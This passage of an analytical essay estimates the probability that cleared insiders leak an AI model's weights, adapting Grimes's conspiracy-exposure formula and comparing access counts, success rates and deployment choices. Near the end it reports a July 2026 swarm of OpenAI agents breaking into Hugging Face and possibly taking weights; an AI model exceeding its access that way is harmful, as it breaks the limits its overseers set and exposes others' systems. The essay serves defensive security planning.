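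People who handle hacking tools appear to steal them more often than cleared people in general commit espionage. The two rates would be equal if about 500,000 people had access to the tools, but the real number must be far smaller. If 50,000 people had access, the theft rate would be 10 times the espionage rate, and if 5,000 did, it would be 100 times (own arithmetic, with invented numbers of people).

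That comparison exaggerates the difference because it picks out hacking tools after two thefts became known. Many other small groups handle valuable secrets, and a fair test would include those that have had no thefts. Herbig's rate is also a minimum. Still, the gap is very large, and the comparison agrees with the earlier evidence about technical staff.

No thefts of weights held by their developers have been confirmed. Suppose ten companies each gave 100 people the ability to copy its weights for three years, a total of 3,000 person-years. If the true rate were one theft per 1,000 person-years, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none (own arithmetic, with invented numbers). So even if every theft became public, seeing none in that time would only make rates above about one per 1,000 person-years unlikely, and that is 2,500 times the rate of known espionage-related offences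 among cleared people.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are not enough to estimate how often people with clearances would leak model weights. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many people held copies and for how long. That rate would also describe researchers and customers without clearances, who faced weaker controls and probably milder penalties than a government administrator would.

Developers could supply much of the missing data. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people have each level of access, along with security violations and statistics on insider risk. They recommend sending these details to regulators confidentially because they could help a malicious insider. Regulators could then estimate a rate for people who handle weights, though the public might never see it.

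## The chance that a permissive model's weights leak

Nobody has measured how often people who can copy model weights leak them. A formula can still convert any assumed rate into the probability of a leak, and trying different values shows which assumptions affect the result most.

### From a yearly rate to a probability

The formula needs four numbers:

- N, the number of people who can copy the weights
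- p, the chance that one of them tries to leak in a given year
- q, the share of attempts that succeed with weights
- T, the number of years

The expected number of leaks is the product of these four numbers. If 500 people have copy access for four years, each has a 10 in a million chance per year of trying to leak the weights, and half of all attempts succeed, the expected number is 500 × 4 × 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.01.

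An expected number isn't a probability, since it can be larger than one. To get a probability, start with the chance that nothing happens. One person gets through one year without leaking with probability 1 − pq. If people act independently, the chance that all of them do so for the whole period is (1 − pq) multiplied by itself N × T times. For small values of pq, that is almost exactly exp(−N·p·q·T), so

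chance of at least one leak = 1 − exp(−N·p·q·T).

When the expected number of leaks is small, the probability of at least one leak is nearly equal to it, so 0.01 expected leaks means a 1 percent chance. As the expected number rises, the probability grows more slowly than it does. One expected leak means a 63 percent chance of at least one, and three mean a 95 percent chance.

The leak rates calculated earlier count only people who succeeded, so they exclude anyone security stopped. With those rates, q is the share of successful document leakers who would also have succeeded in leaking weights. Setting q to 1 assumes that a weight file is no harder to remove than what those leakers took.

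### Grimes's model of how secrets come out

The best-known formula of this kind comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer could stay secret, given the number of people who would have to keep quiet. His formula is

L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

L is the chance that the secret has leaked after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's yearly chance of leaking it. There is no q, because anyone who knows a secret can tell it.

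Grimes estimated p from three real secrets. Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an NSA program that collected internet users' data. Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee experiment, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unreliable forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p.

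| Secret | People | Years until exposure | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's PRISM program | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee experiment | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 |

He used the lowest value for his main results to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. Even so, a moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95 percent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

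Grimes's lowest value is still about 58 times the mass disclosure rate of 7 per 100 million, although both calculations include Snowden's leak. Most of the gap comes from the denominators. Grimes divided by 180,000 person-years, which is six years of one agency's staff, while the mass disclosure rate divides by 60 million person-years of cleared people across the whole government (own arithmetic). Grimes's rate was bound to be high because the agency was chosen for having had a leak.

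### Problems with Grimes's estimates

This is a version of the most common criticism. Hagen (2022) argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that nobody can count the secrets people have kept, so three exposed ones can't show how quickly secrets usually come out. Grimes accepted that his sample might make p too high, but thought his generous headcounts more than made up for it.

The headcounts are generous. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing about PRISM. That figure may not include Snowden, who was a contractor. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. With 300 people, p would be about 409 per million, higher than for the FBI laboratory (own arithmetic).

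Far fewer people understood the Manhattan Project than worked on it. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* cited a 1945 Life magazine article about the project's 129,000 or so workers. Life estimated that probably no more than a few dozen men knew the project's full meaning before Hiroshima, and that perhaps a thousand others knew it involved atoms.

One flaw makes p too high and another makes it too low, and there is no way to tell which effect is larger. A rate calculated over everyone in an agency should be used with an N that also counts everyone. Applying it to a small team whose members can all open the weight file probably understates the risk of a leak.

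Hagen's other objections matter less here. The Tuskegee doctors deceived their patients from 1932, not 1947 as Grimes assumed, and correcting this lowers that estimate of p to about 2.6 per million (own arithmetic). Hagen also points out that a leak doesn't always expose a secret. The AT&T technician Mark Klein described the NSA's access to the company's data in 2006, seven years before Snowden, and little happened. Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Leaked weights need no separate proof, since anyone with the right hardware can run them.

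A less obvious flaw is that Grimes's formula has a ceiling. It uses φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, where it should use the expected number of leaks per year. Because φ can't be larger than one, the probability of exposure in the first year can't exceed 63 percent, however many people know. Reaching 95 percent always takes at least three years, which explains why several of his imaginary conspiracies fail after 3.2 to 3.7 years. With the corrected formula, the moon hoax would reach 95 percent in 1.8 years (own arithmetic). For small groups, the original and corrected formulas nearly agree.

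Readers noticed a different mistake within days. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, points out that Grimes used a formula for a constant leak rate even where the number of conspirators shrinks as they die. His curves therefore rose and then fell, although a leaked secret can't become secret again. Grimes replied the same morning that the point was helpful, that his main results assumed a constant number of people, and that the mistake understated the risk for shrinking groups. His *Correction* (2016) fixed the mistake by adding up the risk over time, but kept the ceiling.

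The rest of the exchange was about whether the paper was still useful. Robbins wrote that nobody could derive a general value of p from three cases when one value was more than 50 times the others. Richard Tol agreed that there were too few observations to support any conclusion. Chris Bauch, the editor who had handled the paper, answered that three estimates were better than none. Bauch has a point, but the three estimates mainly show how widely p can vary.

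Grimes's rates may also not apply to weights, because Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst were all exposing what they saw as wrongdoing, the motive least likely to make someone steal a model. The rates are useful as a low and a high value to try, but they don't measure how often engineers steal models.

### Chat users and administrators

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, had more than 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026. If all of them leaked at the mass disclosure rate for five years, and every attempt succeeded, the expected number of leaks would be

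1,700,000 × 0.00000007 × 1 × 5 = 0.595,

which means a 45 percent chance of at least one (own arithmetic). Using the whole uncertainty interval for the rate, the chance runs from 16 to 76 percent.

This calculation puts the argument from past leaks into numbers. The 45 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a cleared population of 1.7 million would produce a mass disclosure of documents within five years. It is wrong as an estimate of the chance that weights leak, because these users can't copy the weights. Many of them may also lack clearances, so the leak rate among cleared people may not apply to them.

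The table assumes a hypothetical 500 administrators who can copy the weights, such as 25 people at each of 20 hosting sites. It shows the chance of at least one leak in five years at six rates, first if every attempt succeeds and then if one in ten does (own arithmetic).

| Assumed rate | p, per million people per year | Chance if q = 1 | Chance if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass disclosure, all cleared people | 0.07 | 0.02% | 0.002% |
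| Known espionage-related offence by a cleared person | 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Mass disclosure by IT staff | 0.95 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Grimes's low value | 4.09 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| Theft of hacking tools | 40 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Grimes's high value | 245 | 46% | 5.9% |

The rate for IT staff comes from the earlier hypothetical in which administrators make up 5 percent of people with access and commit half of the mass disclosures. The rate for hacking tools assumes that 5,000 people had access to such tools during the decade in which Joshua Schulte and Peter Williams stole them. If 50,000 people had access, the rate would be 4 per million, almost the same as Grimes's low value.

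At Grimes's high value, 500 administrators are about as likely to produce a leak as 1.7 million people at the mass disclosure rate, because the group is 3,400 times smaller but the rate is 3,500 times higher. So we can't conclude that a leak is unlikely just because a few hundred engineers have access instead of a million users.

The top and bottom rows are the hardest to defend. The top row assumes that administrators leak at the same rate as the average clearance holder, which the evidence about technical staff contradicts. The bottom row depends on a single case, a scientist who reported misconduct. The rows for IT staff and hacking tools, which give between 0.2 and 9.5 percent, cover work closer to the job in question, but both depend on invented headcounts.

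Someone who is unsure which rate is right should average the leak chances the rates imply, weighted by how probable each rate is, rather than use only the most likely rate. Suppose a person gives Grimes's low value a 90 percent chance of being right and his high value 10 percent. The overall chance of a leak is then 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 46%, or about 5.5 percent (own arithmetic). The high value contributes 4.6 percentage points of that total, even though this person thinks it is probably wrong.

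### Failed attempts and extra sites

No one has measured q for model weights. AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, offers one benchmark. It counts a developer as secure against a class of attacker if the developer has a 95 percent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Applied to insiders, that standard would make q 0.05 and reduce the 46 percent chance for 500 administrators at Grimes's high value to 3 percent. But a persistent attacker who made 20 independent attempts would still have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once (own arithmetic).

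Strong controls can also lower p, because some people won't try if they expect to fail. Counting only the drop in q therefore probably understates how much the controls help.

More hosting sites usually mean more people. The next table keeps 25 administrators per site, five years and q = 1 (own arithmetic).

| Sites | People who can copy the weights | Chance at Grimes's low value | Chance at his high value |
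|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 8 | 200 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 20 | 500 | 1.0% | 46% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 5.0% | 95% |

The formula can also give the largest group that keeps the chance of a leak below a chosen limit. For a limit of 5 percent over five years, at most about 147,000 people could have copy access at the mass disclosure rate, about 2,500 at Grimes's low value, and 41 at his high value (own arithmetic). RAND's suggested maximum of 20 people with copy access would meet the limit in all three cases.

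### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that leaks are independent and that p is roughly right for everyone. People differ a great deal in how likely they are to leak, but this affects the result less than one might expect. Suppose one administrator in 5,000 has a 10 percent chance per year of leaking and the others have none. The average is 20 per million, and the formula gives a team of 500 a 4.9 percent chance of a leak in five years. The true figure is about 3.9 percent (own arithmetic). The formula's estimate is slightly too high because it counts repeated leaks by the same person as separate chances.

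Unequal risk matters more for deciding what to do. If the team has such a person, taking away that person's access would eliminate the danger, but nobody knows who it is. Removing 100 others at random would usually accomplish nothing.

A political dispute can raise many people's risk of leaking at once. The Pentagon's fight with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons could have given employees on either side a reason to leak, though no publicly known leak of weights followed. Grimes's corrected method of adding up the risk over time still works when the leak rate changes from year to year. With 500 administrators, four quiet years at his low rate and one year at his high rate give a 12 percent chance of a leak. The one bad year accounts for 94 percent of the expected leaks (own arithmetic), so an organization that measured its leak rate in the quiet years would greatly underestimate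 its risk.

A single dispute can also cause several leaks. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a serious dispute in five years, and that such a dispute would cause two leaks on average. The expected number of leaks is then 0.1, and the formula gives a 9.5 percent chance of at least one. But there is a 95 percent chance that no dispute happens, so the real chance of a leak is 4.3 percent (own arithmetic). A second leak of the same weights file would add little to the damage, whereas a second leak of documents could be as damaging as the first.

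Attempts may also succeed or fail together. Setting q to 0.1 means that each thief has a separate 10 percent chance of success. But there may instead be a 10 percent chance that the network has a gap any administrator could use, and a 90 percent chance that it has none. In that case, the risk cannot exceed 10 percent, however many people try. Testing for gaps is valuable because closing one stops everyone who would have used it.

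### How long a stolen model stays ahead

T is usually the length of the deployment, but stolen weights are worth much less after someone publishes an equally good model. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, includes a May 2026 estimate of how long that takes. Since January, the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on the institute's index of general ability. The gap was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

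The lag depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, while on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly it was about seven. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that also applies to the index, the real lag is nearly eight months.

If T is four months, the chance that at least one of 500 administrators leaks a particular model while it is still ahead is 0.07 percent at Grimes's low value and 4 percent at his high one. Doubling the lag roughly doubles both figures. But if the company keeps delivering new models, there is always one worth stealing. Fifteen models, each ahead for four months, cover five years and bring the chance of at least one leak at the high value back to 46 percent (own arithmetic). Open competitors limit how long each leak gives outsiders an advantage, but they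 don't make it much less likely that a leading model leaks at some point.

Open competitors can't catch up with a model trained on classified material, because its value comes from the secrets it learned. If those stay sensitive for 20 years, T grows 60-fold from four months. At Grimes's low value, the chance of a leak with 500 administrators rises from 0.07 percent to 4 percent (own arithmetic), assuming that somebody keeps a copy throughout and the number of people with access stays the same.

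### Why one might expect a leak, or not

One reason to expect a leak is that capable models have leaked before. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Insiders also steal from companies with strong security. Thiergart gave the example of an engineer who left Google, widely seen as a leader in security, with more than 500 documents about secret chip designs. Restricting access to a small group didn't protect the hacking tools that Schulte and Williams stole, because both were among the few people who could copy them.

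The number of targets is also growing as more companies supply classified networks and keep replacing their models. Foreign intelligence services can try to raise p by recruiting the engineers. At the 2 percent risk per person in Sella Nevo's example, a leak among 500 people would be practically certain (own arithmetic). AI models that find software flaws could also give ordinary users a way to reach the weights. If 1.7 million users attempted this at the mass disclosure rate, and one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the chance of a leak over five years would be 0.6 percent (own arithmetic). That is lower than the risk from 500 administrators at Grimes's low value, so even then most of the danger could come from the administrators.

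One argument against a high chance of a leak is that tens of millions of person-years, over decades, have produced very few mass disclosures and fairly few known spies. The rate for IT staff is more than ten times that of all cleared people, but it still gives a group of 500 administrators only a 0.2 percent chance of a leak in five years. The much higher rates all come from groups chosen because they had already had a leak or theft. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks came from outsiders, not from vetted administrators.

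An administrator would also have to get a very large file past controls that most document leakers never faced, and might have less reason to try, because open-weight models may match the leaked model within months.

Both sides can agree that chat users don't count and that hundreds or a few thousand people probably do. They disagree mainly about p, the rate for people who handle weights. The six rates tried earlier for 500 administrators differ by a factor of up to 3,500. Plausible values of N differ by a factor of perhaps 10, those of T by 15 (from four months to five years), and those of q by 10 to 100, depending on how well one thinks the controls work.

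More years without a theft will narrow the range between Grimes's high and low values only slowly. To rule out his high value with 95 percent confidence, the industry would need about 12,000 person-years of copy access without a theft. If 1,000 people have such access, that would take 12 years, and ruling out his low value would take more than 700 (own arithmetic). Both calculations assume that every theft becomes known, which is unlikely for thefts by foreign states.

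### Published forecasts

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the chance that a cleared insider will leak a government's permissive model. Questions on forecasting sites have been broader or narrower than this.

The closest forecast comes from the Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab…*, which covers theft or leaks before 2030. Only six people had answered it when the site featured it among forecasts for 2025. The page showed both 57 and 65 percent, and it's unclear which was the crowd's median. Either would be high, but the question covers every frontier developer and includes theft by hackers, so the forecast isn't comparable with the figures for 500 administrators.

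Traders in a market listed on the forecasting site Mantic forecast whether a major AI company will announce that someone stole its weights. One trader commented there that the April 2026 breach involving Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the closest any of the four named companies had come, but that it clearly didn't count because the weights weren't taken. Relying on announcements makes the question easy to settle, but it leaves out thefts that companies keep quiet or never discover.

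AI agents might also steal weights. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish models. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, 14 forecasters gave a 7 percent chance of confirmation that the agents had taken any OpenAI weights. The formula could include AI agents in N if they have access to weight files, but the record of human leakers isn't a basis for estimating their p.

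Forecasters have a short record on this subject. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 people gave a 1 percent chance that Meta's OPT-175B would leak or be stolen by hackers by the end of the year. It didn't, but Meta's LLaMA leaked a few months later. Two models can't show whether 1 percent was too low, but LLaMA's leak is a reason not to assume that a model will stay secure because an earlier one did.

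### Which deployment choices matter most

The table starts with 500 administrators at 20 sites for five years and changes one thing at a time. It uses Grimes's high value, which makes the differences easy to see. Lower rates would shrink all the percentages but keep them in the same order. The effects on q are assumed, not measured (own arithmetic).

| Choice | Input that changes | Chance of a leak |
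|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 46% |
| Twice as many chat users | None | 46% |
| Deployment ends after one year | T falls to 1 | 12% |
| A second approver stops nine thefts in ten | q falls to 0.1 | 5.9% |
| One site of 25 people instead of 20 sites | N falls to 25 | 3.0% |
| Hardware stops 99 thefts in 100 | q falls to 0.01 | 0.6% |

Hardware that never releases the weights could have the largest effect, but most of it has not been built yet. Reducing the number of sites that hold the weights works now, and a company or agency can check whether it has done so. Grimes similarly concluded that conspiracies that stay secret probably do so because few people know about them, not because those people are unusually discreet. One central cloud service therefore has a clear advantage over separate servers in many offices, even if those servers have no outside connection. The advantage is smaller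 if all the central site's administrators can open the weights file and the offices' administrators cannot.

T is harder to control, because nobody wants to give up a useful model after four months. Agencies can still delete old versions, which matters most for versions trained on secrets. Loosening a model's filters doesn't change N, q or T. It could raise p if it angers the people who run the model, or if buyers will pay more for a version that refuses less. If the filters are outside the weights, though, loosening them doesn't change what a buyer receives.

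The government's choices also affect only part of the total risk, because the developer keeps its own copy. The combined chance of a leak depends on the sum of the expected leaks from both. If 20 employees at the developer have Grimes's high leak rate and 500 government administrators have his low one, the expected leaks over five years are 0.0245 from the developer and 0.0102 from the government. The combined chance of a leak is then 3.4 percent, and the government's administrators account for about 29 percent of the expected leaks (own arithmetic). In this example, removing the model from every government network would still leave a 2.4 percent chance of a leak from the developer.
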